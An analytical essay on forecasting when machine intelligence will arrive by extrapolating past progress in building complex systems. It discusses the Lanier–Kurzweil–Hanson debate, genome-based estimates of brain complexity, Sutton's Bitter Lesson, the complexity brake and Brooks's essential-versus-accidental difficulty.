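# Will progress in artificial intelligence follow the past rate of progress in building complex systems?

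## The forecast and the assumptions it needs

Over the past two centuries people have built more and more complicated things, from locomotives to operating systems and spacecraft. One way to guess when somebody will build a machine with the general intelligence of a person is to treat it as just one more of these. The forecaster looks at how fast the ability to build complex systems has grown, assumes it will keep growing at the same rate, and works out when it will be great enough to build such a machine. In this same-rate forecast, progress toward machine intelligence matches the past rate of progress in building complex systems.

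Nobody needs a theory of intelligence to make this forecast, which is much of its attraction. It does rest on four things, and most disputes about it turn out to be disputes about one of them:

1. a measure of complexity, on which a word processor and a spacecraft both have a place;
2. a past rate of growth on that measure;
3. the level on that measure that machine intelligence requires;
4. the assumption that machine intelligence is the same kind of system as the ones behind the past rate, so that engineers will reach it by the same kind of work.

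The complexity of a built system is the amount of interdependent detail that must be right for it to work. For example, one wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas a novel with a misprint on every page is still readable.

Alan Turing made a brief forecast of this type in the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation (Turing, 1950). He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits to play the game well, about half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* held. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he estimated that sixty people working for fifty years might do the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". His arithmetic is right, since a million days of work shared among sixty people comes to about 46 years without a day off.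 But Turing gave up the fourth assumption almost at once and proposed that people teach a machine instead of writing out its whole program.

### Two formulas

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year. The time it takes to double, its doubling time, then stays constant, and the forecast is a matter of counting doublings:

> time = doubling time × log₂(required level / present level)

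The logarithm to base 2 gives the number of doublings needed to get from the present level to the required one. Suppose that machine intelligence needs a thousand times the complexity that engineers can manage today. That is about ten doublings, since ten doublings make 1,024. They would take 60 years if the doubling time is six years, and 10 years if it is one year.

Errors in the required level have little effect on the forecast date when growth is fast. Setting the level a thousand times too low makes the date too early by about ten doublings, which is ten years if the doubling time is one year and sixty years if it is six. An error of a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time.

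Where progress adds the same amount each year, the sum is simpler:

> time = remaining fraction / fraction gained per year

A field that has covered 40 percent of the distance to its goal and covers another 1 percent each year has 60 years left. Turing's forecast is also linear, since his sixty programmers would finish 2 percent of the work each year. If they had started at that rate and doubled their output every six years, they would have finished in about seventeen years. The linear formula still depends on the required level, because anyone who estimates the fraction completed has to judge the total distance. It looks less demanding only because it contains a fraction and no absolute measure.

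Forecasters still use the exponential formula. The time-horizon-extension method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) projects forward the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. *Timelines Forecast* also examines faster-than-exponential growth, where each doubling takes less time than the one before. Assuming a constant doubling time gives a date that is too late if doublings get shorter, and too early if they get longer.

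### Lanier, Kurzweil and Hanson on the past rate

The doubling times of one year and six years in the example come from an argument at the turn of the century. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, started it by attacking the belief that faster chips would bring thinking machines more or less by themselves. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) granted that the speed of computing at a given price doubled about every year and a half, but wrote that "our core techniques and technologies for software simply haven't kept up with hardware". He admitted that speech recognition and translation had improved. But ten years earlier his laptop had taken an hour to index his files for searching, while his new, far faster laptop had to run overnight. He explained that doubling the size of a problem usually much more than doubles the time a computer needs, and that disks had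 grown faster than the connections to them.

That complaint is about how fast programs run, and we can infer little from it about how large a program people can build. Lanier's point about brittleness matters more here. Software "breaks before it bends", as he put it, and the larger a program becomes, the more of it is old code, written for other purposes, that programmers must reconcile with the new. If he is right, each addition takes more effort than the last, and keeping the doubling time steady requires ever more people or ever better methods. (Paul Allen and Mark Greaves later made a related claim, the complexity brake, about the study of natural systems.) Lanier did not claim to know whether the trouble lies in software itself or in the habits of programmers.

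The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of Lanier's main targets, answered the following summer in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He agreed that software improves more slowly than hardware but denied that it was stuck. He estimated that software productivity, the amount of working system that people deliver per unit of effort, doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles about every year. As evidence he cited his own career, in which three or four people now achieved in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years before. If a dozen people took one year and three or four now take three months, the gain is roughly fourteenfold, or a doubling every six or seven years, which fits his estimate. But this evidence is one developer's memory of his own teams, on projects that he judged comparable.

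Kurzweil's essay also includes figures that imply a much faster rate. He wrote that speech recognition software with a vocabulary of 1,000 words cost $5,000 in 1985, while a package with 100,000 words cost $50 in 2001. That is a ten-thousandfold gain in words per dollar in sixteen years, or a doubling every fourteen or fifteen months. Cheaper hardware and a mass market must account for some of the gain, and words per dollar is a poor measure of complexity. Still, it is a little alarming that a single essay can supply two rates for the same industry that differ by a factor of five.

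Kurzweil thought that engineers underrate exponential growth because they are too close to the work. His example was a group of biochemists in 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome when they heard of a plan to finish it in fifteen years. At an unchanged pace the rest would take 9,999 years, and even with the advances they expected, it looked like centuries of work. If yearly output doubles each year, the rest takes about thirteen years. The story is a good warning against the linear formula but weak evidence about software, because Kurzweil picked it after the fact from a field where progress had turned out to be exponential. Lanier had already raised this worry in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), where he asked whether such trends can predict anything or only connect milestones that somebody chose to fit. Kurzweil replied that his curves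 become clearer as he adds points, and that when one technology levels off another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. That reply is about computing hardware, and for software he offered only the six-year estimate, without a curve.

Kurzweil expected the software of intelligence around 2030. He counted on researchers to scan the brain, understand it through detailed models, and then imitate its design. He did not get his date from the six-year doubling time, which allows fewer than five doublings in the 29 years from 2001, a gain of less than thirtyfold.

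Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former AI researcher, stated the same-rate forecast plainly in *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He said the most reasonable default was to assume that "future AI progress looks like past computer science progress", and even like technical progress in other areas. He argued that innovation in nearly every field consists of many small steps and a few larger ones, and he saw no sign that AI differed. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

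Hanson offered the past rate as a default, which is weaker than a prediction. He counted past experience only while the field remains in "a similar regime", with similar problems, tools, people and incentives. He also insisted that a forecaster needs some idea of how much progress the goal requires and how much has already been made, because the past rate alone cannot give a date. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, puts more weight on this second requirement. He contrasts extrapolating from past AI capabilities with reasoning from the brain's abilities and resource use, the supply of training data and the cost of telling a system whether it has done well. He thinks extrapolation is not enough without an understanding of how hard the tasks are.

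### What to count

Lanier was writing about technique, Kurzweil about output per programmer and Hanson about research progress, so all three could be right. Answering the question of whether AI will follow the past rate requires choosing a measure of progress.

Lines of code are the obvious measure of software, because they are easy to count. NASA (2015), in a study of flight software dated March 2009, found that the software in some areas of the agency was growing tenfold every ten years. At that rate, it doubles about every three years and grows a thousandfold in 30 years, half the time Kurzweil's estimate gives. The two figures do not conflict, because an agency can get more lines by hiring more programmers or reusing code from an earlier mission, without anyone becoming more productive.

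The NASA study does not treat line count as a reliable measure of complexity, and it discusses size and complexity in separate chapters so that readers don't confuse them. It defines complexity as "how hard something is to understand or verify". Some complexity is essential, because it follows from what the mission requires. The rest is incidental, which means that it comes from design decisions and that better decisions would remove it. A clumsy program can therefore have more lines than an elegant one that does the same job. The definition is awkward for forecasters, because training people to understand a system makes the system less complex. The study notes that what people once considered complex became routine as they learned better ways.

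One can also measure complexity by counting parts or the connections between them, but counting parts can be misleading. A car has more parts than a bicycle and is more complex, but Standish (2008) points out in *Concept and Definition of Complexity* that a pile of sand has an enormous number of parts too. The sand has more parts than the car, but specifying the car takes far more information: the car needs a whole book of blueprints, while for the sand it is enough to know that it consists of grains and how many there are. The size of software can mislead in the same way. A table of 100,000 postcodes is longer than the program that steers a small rocket, but a wrong entry in the table affects only one address.

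Counting connections comes closer to measuring interdependent detail. *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety*, from an avionics project, counts the ways a fault in one element could spread to another, because each possible path needs its own argument in the safety case. The researchers could then compare the total with the time reviewers have. No such count exists for most systems in the historical record.

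Design information is the shortest description from which somebody could build the system, excluding whatever the system learns afterwards. Gell-Mann and Lloyd defend a closely related measure, effective complexity, which is the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. They include only regularities because the shortest description of a random string of letters is about as long as the string, and few people would call a random string complex. Repetition, by contrast, adds almost nothing to a short description, so sandpiles and postcode tables no longer cause the same trouble. However, no general procedure can find the shortest description. Cosma Shalizi jokes in his notes on *Complexity Measures* that writers on the subject always praise the shortest-program measure and then set it aside "as useless for any practical application". A short description can also take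 a great deal of work to use. Standish compares an almanac of tide tables with the equations of motion for the Earth, Moon and Sun. Both contain the same information, but a sailor with pencil and paper would much rather have the almanac.

Finally, a forecaster can ask how long a skilled person would need to do the work. This measure applies to almost any task, and evaluators of AI systems now use it to state a system's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. But a longer task can be less interdependent than a shorter one. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it is nearly impossible to divide an hour of debugging one failing test among several people, whereas an eight-hour job such as a simple browser game is somewhat easier to divide. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, written by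 someone who played a leading role in software projects of one person-year and of roughly a hundred, adds that running a large project is difficult in itself, beyond the difficulty of its tasks.

### Written and learned complexity

All these measures come from systems whose complexity is written, meaning that people specified the detail by hand. Learned complexity is detail that a training process puts into a model. Programmers write the code that sets up and trains a modern neural network, and the training then adjusts billions of numbers that no person chose.

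Turing drew this distinction before the technology existed. He estimated that sixty programmers would need fifty years to write the whole program, so he proposed writing only a program for a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and leaving the rest to education. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He also expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine.

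Kurzweil made a similar case from biology. He estimated that the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information without its repetitions, and that describing the brain's connections alone would take a million times as much. The genome specifies processes of growth, and chance and experience supply the rest. He concluded that engineers could use self-organizing methods such as neural networks to make systems more complex without the brittleness that Lanier complained of in hand-written programs. Lanier had looked at one such method, software that evolves, and reported that more than a decade of work on it had produced nothing that improved software in general.

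The same-rate forecast depends heavily on which complexity one counts. By NASA's definition, a trained network is about as complex as a thing can be, because hardly anyone can understand or verify what is in it. Yet its builders did not have to understand it to build it, whereas understanding and building mostly went together in the engineering records behind the past rate. If only the written part counts, machine intelligence may need much less complexity than the size of a brain suggests, and Turing's billion digits could be far too many. If the learned part counts as well, the required level is huge, but data and computing power supply most of it, and those need not grow at the pace of software productivity. The forecast could still hold if human effort sets the pace even for learned systems, because people must find the training methods, prepare the data and check the results. Whether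 it does is an empirical question, and the figures of Lanier, Kurzweil and Hanson are not enough to settle it.

The evidence addresses the four assumptions unevenly. Theory and biology help with the required level, mainly by putting limits on how much design information a mind needs. Engineering records can be used to estimate past rates and to see how much those rates depend on the measure, but nearly all the records are of written systems. The long-run history of technology gives an idea of how often steady trends break. Expert estimates supply the fraction in the linear formula, but they are only as reliable as the experts' sense of the whole distance. Tests of AI systems give a rate for AI itself, so we don't have to assume that it belongs in the same class as bridges and operating systems, though test tasks are usually tidier than real projects. If AI raises engineering productivity,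 the rate of progress in building complex systems will depend on progress in AI. Neither formula includes this effect, but studies of engineers who work with AI address it.

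## How complex is the system that has to be built?

The exponential formula requires an estimate of how complex a system must be to achieve machine intelligence. The human brain is the obvious system to measure because it is the only one known to have the intelligence required. It has about a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion connections, which is a discouraging level of complexity. Kurzweil thought it was wrong to count these parts, because a brain grows from a genome, and the information in a genome would fit on a memory stick.

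### The argument from the genome

Kurzweil's best-known version of the argument dates from 2010. PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, quotes a press summary of it in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, which he wrote that August to attack it. With the conclusion that Kurzweil drew elsewhere, it goes like this:

1. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each carries two bits of information, so the whole genome holds six billion bits, or roughly 800 million bytes.
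2. Much of this is repetition. Lossless compression, which shortens a file without discarding anything, leaves about 50 million bytes.
3. About half of the remainder concerns the brain, which makes 25 million bytes.
4. That is as much information as a million lines of code.
5. Engineers already write programs of that length, so the design of a brain is not too complex for them.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed that a million lines might be enough. Turing guessed a billion binary digits, which is 125 million bytes. Kurzweil's estimate is a fifth of that, and he reached it by a different method.

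Kurzweil's estimate of the size of the compressed genome changed over the years. *One Half of an Argument* (2001) put it at 23 million bytes, and his contribution to *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) put it at only 12 million. A talk by Kurzweil (2006) gave 30 to 100 million, as did his *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, which refers readers to his 2005 book for the analysis. Kurzweil (2007) raised the lower end to 50 million. The smallest and largest figures differ by a factor of eight, or three doublings, which is 18 years at his estimate that software productivity doubles every six years. Despite these changes, he concluded in 2007, as he had in 2001, that the design was smaller than Microsoft Word.

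To explain how so little information could produce a brain, Kurzweil often cited the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture that a computer draws from a six-letter formula. His biological example was the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons and helps people learn skills such as catching a ball. By his account, the genome describes four types of neuron and how they connect, then in effect adds an instruction to repeat the pattern ten billion times with some random variation. He estimated the length of this description as a few thousand bytes in 2006 and tens of thousands in 2007. A child's cerebellum then fills with information as she learns to walk and talk.

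The core of this is ordinary neuroscience. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, made a similar calculation without relying on compression at all. He reckoned that the human genome can hold at most about a gigabyte. In a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, it takes about 37 bits to name the neuron at the far end of one connection, so a full list of connections would need:

> 10¹⁴ connections × log₂(10¹¹) bits ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

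A complete list of the connections in a human brain would be roughly half a million times larger than what the human genome could hold, even if the genome encoded nothing else. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing the connections. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so its genome could hold a complete list.

Kurzweil's figures, however, give an absurd answer when put into the exponential formula. If machine intelligence requires 25 million bytes and engineers could already manage more than that in 2001, the logarithm is negative and they should have built the machine before then. Kurzweil himself did not expect the software until around 2030. The length of the design was therefore not what held engineers back.

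### A genome needs a cell

Myers's main complaint was that a genome does nothing by itself. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote. The program, in his view, is the development of the organism, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Anyone who wanted to derive a brain from 50 million bytes would have to simulate all of that development.

Myers gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids, which he thought Kurzweil's accounting would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps to control how cells multiply, but nobody could tell that from its sequence. Biologists learned it by altering one protein and measuring what happened to others. Myers added that nobody could yet work out from a protein's sequence how it folds. Programs such as AlphaFold have since become good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but a protein's shape is only the first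 part of what Myers wanted to know.

He has a point. The genome alone doesn't contain all of the brain's design information, because the length of a description depends on what reads it. A ten-line program in a modern language is short partly because somebody else wrote the language. The genome is short partly because an egg cell reads it and chemistry does the rest without instructions. Kurzweil's comparison with Microsoft Word also leaves out the operating system that Word runs on, but engineers already have operating systems, while they have no programmable equivalent of an egg cell.

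It is hard to say how much complexity the cell adds, because cells do a lot of work, such as feeding themselves, that a thinking machine would not have to copy. Kurzweil also proposed replacing whole clusters of neurons with algorithms that do the same job, not building a brain by simulating the genome. In the reply that Myers quotes in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, he says he used the genome only to rebut the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code.

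In that second post Myers went further and denied that the information in a seed limits the complexity of what grows from it. He wrote that nobody would count the transistors in an Intel processor and conclude that operating systems and computer games must be simple. I don't think this comparison works as a general reply.

Programmers wrote those games and loaded them onto the processor from outside, so the comparison fits what a brain takes in from the world, but not growth that runs without outside input. The starting state and rules of such a process fully describe its result, however intricate the result looks. Random events in an embryo lengthen the description of any one brain, but a builder can substitute any random numbers for those events.

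Kurzweil had limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment. The neurologist Steven Novella replied, in Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs visual input, binocular vision needs both eyes, the motor system needs movement against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. Experience therefore helps to form the brain's design as well as its memories. This is persuasive as biology, but most of the input would be easy for a builder to supply. Children learn to see in deserts and in cities, so any ordinary scenery seems to be enough, and nobody has to write it into the design.

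Both critics also disputed the idea of billions of repeated modules. Novella pointed out that each copy has its own pattern of connections to the rest of the brain and the body. He thought the primary visual cortex, where neurons form a grid that matches the field of view, was an unusually easy case. Myers wrote that every pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, is unique, and that the genome does not specify the differences. But if so, the differences come from chance or experience, neither of which makes the design longer. The differences do make a finished brain harder to understand, which is a problem for anyone who plans to copy one.

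### Short designs can be hard to find

Much of this dispute comes from confusing how long a design is, how much work it takes to find, and how much the system learns once it is running. Kurzweil makes a decent case that the design is short, but we can infer very little from that about the work of finding it. For example, the formula for the Mandelbrot set is six characters long, but a person who had only the picture could study it for years without working out the formula.

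Evolution found the brain's design through an enormous search. Zador describes two nested loops. In the outer loop, evolution selected among quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years, while in the inner loop each animal learns during its life. He argues that the outer loop accounts for most of what animals can do. Spiders hunt from birth and colts walk within hours, which leaves hardly any time for learning. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

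Human children learn for much longer, but they can't be learning the way many artificial networks do. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about images that trained on more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year. A blank network also lacks the results of the outer loop, which a child is born with, so its training has to do the work of both loops.

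Zador's laboratory later tried the idea of a compressed design on artificial networks. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used a network that recognises handwritten digits and has about 600,000 weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections. A far smaller network, standing in for the genome, had to generate all of those weights by taking the labels of any two neurons and outputting the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to its weights, used the small one to regenerate the large one, and repeated the cycle.

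A "genome" of about 2,000 numbers produced a large network that read 94 percent of new digits correctly without further training, compared with 98 percent for a large network that learned in the usual way. When the researchers compressed the weights more than a thousandfold, the network still read 79 percent correctly.

This network had a short design, but nobody could have written its 2,000 numbers by hand. The researchers found them only by repeatedly training the full-size network on the data. The design was also narrow, since it gave the network no head start in recognising pictures of clothes, although in a harder test with colour photographs, part of the design did help with reading house numbers. Digit recognition is an easy task, and we can't infer from it how far anyone could compress a mind. The example is still useful because it shows, in a system small enough to check, that a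 short design can take a lot of effort to find.

### Training code and trained weights

The digit network also shows that the length of a training program has little to do with the size of the network it produces. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), a layer of 800 units and 10 outputs, which makes 784 × 800 + 800 × 10 = 635,200 connections. Changing the 800 to 8,000 would add one character to the program and multiply the number of connections by ten.

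Suppose, to use round numbers, that a developer writes a million lines of code, or 25 million bytes by Kurzweil's conversion, and uses them to train a language model with a hundred billion weights of two bytes each. The weights take up 200 billion bytes, eight thousand times as much as the code. The project is about as complex as Kurzweil's design for a brain if only the code counts, and thousands of times as complex if the weights count too.

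The code is too short to contain the information in those weights. A language model gets most of it from text that people wrote for other reasons. Myers's comparison with the processor does apply here, because the content comes from outside the code. Zador notes that the task of a Go program, by contrast, can be stated in a sentence: given the rules, find the network that plays as well as possible. A system that learns by playing against itself needs no human games, so the rules and a short program contain nearly everything that determines the result, though running the program takes a lot of computation.

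Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers have had to relearn this repeatedly over the field's 70 years. Chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity.

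If Sutton is right, machine intelligence needs rather little complexity written by people. The most relevant past rate would be the fall in the cost of computation, which he considers the ultimate reason for the pattern, and software productivity would matter much less. His examples are mostly contests with a clear score, and he chose them with hindsight, but the language models that followed have largely supported his view.

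Zador thought a machine would have to share the brain's design principles to do what people do. He proposed the intelligence of a mouse as a sensible first goal, from which human intelligence might be only a small step. Language models have since learned to write essays and computer programs before anyone has built a machine with the intelligence of a mouse. Estimating the required complexity from the genome is therefore risky, however carefully one compresses it, because a machine that works differently from a brain could need more or less design information than a brain does.

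### What people still build by hand

Sutton's history leaves out a good deal of human work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to him in *A Better Lesson*. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarizes Brooks's argument as being that search and learning succeeded in Sutton's examples because people had made good choices of design and architecture. Sutton grants that modern vision networks build in convolution, which means applying the same small filter at every position in an image. Zador traces that idea partly to studies of the visual cortex. People had to come up with convolution, even though it adds only a few lines to a program.

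The training program is only one part of what a developer has to build. Other software gathers the data, removes duplicates and junk, and feeds the rest to the processors. More software keeps thousands of processors working on the same training run and recovers when some of them fail. When a model learns from rewards, people also build environments for it to practise in, such as simulated offices or sets of programming problems with automatic checks. If a check is faulty, the model learns the wrong thing. People write all of this as they write other complex software, and there is no obvious reason why the past rate of progress in software engineering should not apply to it.

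How much this complexity slows AI progress depends on how tightly the parts are connected. The parts of the software that coordinates the processors rely heavily on one another, so one fault can stop a training run or corrupt its results unnoticed. Many people can work at once on a collection of ten thousand training environments because, like the entries in a table of postcodes, the environments are largely separate. Developers can therefore speed up progress by hiring if new abilities mainly require more environments, but extra staff will help less if those abilities require a better system for the whole training run.

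### The missing mark on the trend line

Even with an agreed measure and a perfectly steady trend, a forecaster has to know where on the trend line machine intelligence begins. According to *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, nobody knows this, although extending a steady line by another year or two often works. The supplement gives the example of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word in a text. Researchers can project perplexity forward, but they can't tell how well a model with a given perplexity will play chess until they run it.

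The critics of the genome argument had already raised much the same problem about the brain. Myers complained that Kurzweil could not measure how much scientists knew, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning. Those are the present level, the required level and the rate, which are all the terms in the formula. Novella thought it was "utter folly" to predict when somebody would solve a problem without knowing how complex it was.

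Kurzweil's design for a brain takes 25 million bytes, while Zador's full list of connections would take about 460 trillion, some 18 million times as many. That is a difference of about 24 doublings, so using the larger figure puts the predicted date 24 years later if the doubling time is one year and about 145 years later if it is six. Neither figure is a firm limit, since a machine need not resemble a brain. The linear formula has the same weakness.

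A forecaster can still assign probabilities to different levels and accept a wide range of dates. The objection also has less force when the measure is the length of the tasks a system can complete, because a given task length has a practical meaning. A forecast that machines will finish month-long projects by a certain year would be useful even if people still disagreed about whether the machines were intelligent.

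## Does building get harder as systems grow more complex?

Even if we knew exactly where on the trend line machine intelligence begins, the trend might not continue that far. If each step takes more work than the last, a rate measured on simple systems is too optimistic for complex ones. Lanier suspected this was true of old code. Others have given more general reasons to expect a slowdown, and some have expressed them as equations.

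### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They were attacking Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045, a point after which machines far more intelligent than people would change the world beyond prediction. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks their argument into premises, roughly as follows:

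1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Nobody will understand the brain well enough by 2045, because neuroscience has barely begun and does not advance exponentially.
4. Copying a brain takes much of the same understanding, since a scan does not show how the parts behave.
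5. AI researchers are far from building an equivalent from scratch, and their progress is not exponential either.
6. Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045.

The complexity brake is one of Allen and Greaves's main reasons for expecting slow progress in both neuroscience and AI. They wrote that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more they have to extend their theories. The brain is especially hard to understand in this way. In a passage quoted in *The Complexity Brake*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, they contrast it with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. Evolution refined each circuit of the brain separately, so neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look.

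Kling thought that complexity had also slowed progress in cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world had seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another replied that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody knew was there. Both have a point. Newton left physicists with more to explain, but he also made it far easier to calculate where a planet or a cannonball will go, and engineers mostly need that kind of calculation.

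The essay's main weakness is that it contains no rates of progress. AI Impacts comments that, without comparable measures of progress in brain science and AI, it is hard to know whether slow progress with a long way to go rules out any particular date.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of his reply. Allen and Greaves had said that his law of accelerating returns, like other extrapolations, would work until it didn't. Kurzweil compared the law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thought the same was true of single projects and technology as a whole. The comparison is rather generous to his law, because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the statistics of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil had no derivation for a constant doubling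 time. To the claim that every circuit in the brain is unique, he replied with the argument from the genome.

He added that he was only looking for ideas from biology that might speed up AI. He said that much of the field "has progressed without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

*Existential risk from AI*, a page of extracts from an essay, includes the premise that "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software". Developers of language models have since built capable systems without a detailed theory of the brain or a scan of one, though neuroscience had supplied a few hints, such as convolution. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a character in a dialogue compares this with flight. He argues that the key variables for AI are network size and training time, just as engine power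 and weight were for aircraft.

Allen and Greaves could still be right about neuroscience. Trained networks are hard to understand for some of the same reasons as brains, so the complexity brake may also slow the people who study them. That would affect forecasts of when people can safely rely on such systems much more than forecasts of when somebody can build them.

### How much better tools can help

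Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina (not the roboticist who replied to Sutton), had written about the difficulty of building software 25 years earlier. *No Silver Bullet* (1986) divided it into essential difficulty, which lies in the problem, and accidental difficulty, which comes from the tools. In a payroll system, for example, the tax rules and their many exceptions are essential, while a slow computer or an awkward programming language is accidental. NASA's study later made much the same distinction, between essential and incidental complexity.

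A better tool can remove only the accidental part, so there is a limit to what it can do:

> greatest possible gain in productivity = 1 / (1 − accidental share of the work)

If half of the work is accidental, a tool that removed all the accidental work would double productivity. A tenfold gain would require at least nine-tenths of the work to be accidental, and Brooks doubted that it was. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

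Brooks's history of programming tools fits this pattern. Most observers credited high-level languages, which let people write in terms closer to the problem than to the machine, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. A gain that large means the drudgery they removed had taken up at least four-fifths of the work. Nobody can remove it a second time, and Brooks expected less from each later language. Time-sharing gave programmers quick answers from a shared computer, so they no longer lost their train of thought while waiting for results. That gain is limited too, because people don't notice delays shorter than about a tenth of a second.

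Brooks thought that many innovations together should eventually bring a tenfold improvement. He ruled out a doubling every two years, as in hardware, but Kurzweil's six-year doubling time gives only about a threefold gain per decade, well within Brooks's limit. However, if most past gains came from removing accidental difficulty, the past rate depended partly on removing difficulties that can be removed only once. To get around this, Brooks recommended buying existing programs where possible, since a company that buys its payroll system avoids the essential work too.

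Essential difficulty also grows with size. When two parts of a program are alike, programmers merge them into one, so a larger program has more *different* parts. These interact, and Brooks concluded that complexity grows much faster than size. *Agentic Software* (2026) puts a formula to the idea. Among n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may or may not interact, so the number of possible patterns of interaction is:

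> 2^(n(n − 1)/2)

Five components can be connected in 1,024 patterns, and ten in about 35 trillion. These counts are upper bounds, and real systems fall far below them. If engineers let each of a hundred components interact with only five others, they have to manage 250 connections out of 4,950 possible pairs. Doubling the number of components then only doubles the number of connections. *Agentic Software* says that dividing a system into modules does not change how complexity grows in the long run, but this is true only if the number of connections per component keeps rising.

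Several writers have applied Brooks's distinction to generative AI. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) says that generative AI can take over boilerplate and some debugging, but that understanding users, designing abstractions and keeping software secure remain as hard as before. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) says that checking and integrating generated code may offset some of the gain.

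This is plausible, but the distinction alone cannot settle the matter. Brooks's limit applies only to tools that leave essential work to people. A system that could propose a good architecture, or notice that two requirements conflict, would be doing essential work, which the formula does not limit. Finding out whether AI does such work well requires studies of real projects. Brooks's limit also does not apply to learned complexity, although people still have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

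### Why tangled designs improve slowly

Brooks described the effect of interdependence in words. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, calculated it for a simple model. Their technology consists of components, each with its own cost. Changing one component also changes the cost of some others. For example, a factory that replaces a forklift with a conveyor belt may have to change the steps before and after it. Each attempt at innovation goes like this:

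1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find its cluster, which is the component itself and the d − 1 others that depend on it.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the changes if the cluster as a whole has become cheaper, and otherwise discard them.

Take a single component that affects nothing else, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it now costs 0.1, a random replacement is cheaper one time in ten, and on average a cheaper one costs half as much. Both the chance of success and the size of the gain shrink as the cost falls, so improvement slows down:

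> change in cost per attempt ≈ −½ × cost²

Over many attempts, the cost falls in proportion to 1/attempts. With three components in a cluster, costing 0.1 each, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3. That happens only about once in 220 attempts. Halving all the costs cuts the chance of success to an eighth, compared with a half for the single component. The general result is a power law:

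> cost ∝ attempts^(−1/(γd))

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of one component. In the simplest case γ is 1, and only the size of the cluster matters:

| Components in a cluster (d) | Tenfold attempts cut the cost by a factor of | Halving the cost takes this many times the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 8 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1,024 |

Real industries often report that costs fall by about 20 percent each time total production doubles, which corresponds to γd = 3.

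The total number of components does not affect the exponent. A technology with more components takes longer to settle into the power law, but then improves at the same rate. Building larger systems therefore need not slow improvement if engineers keep the clusters small. This is a reason to divide systems into modules, and it makes Brooks's point about size seem less worrying.

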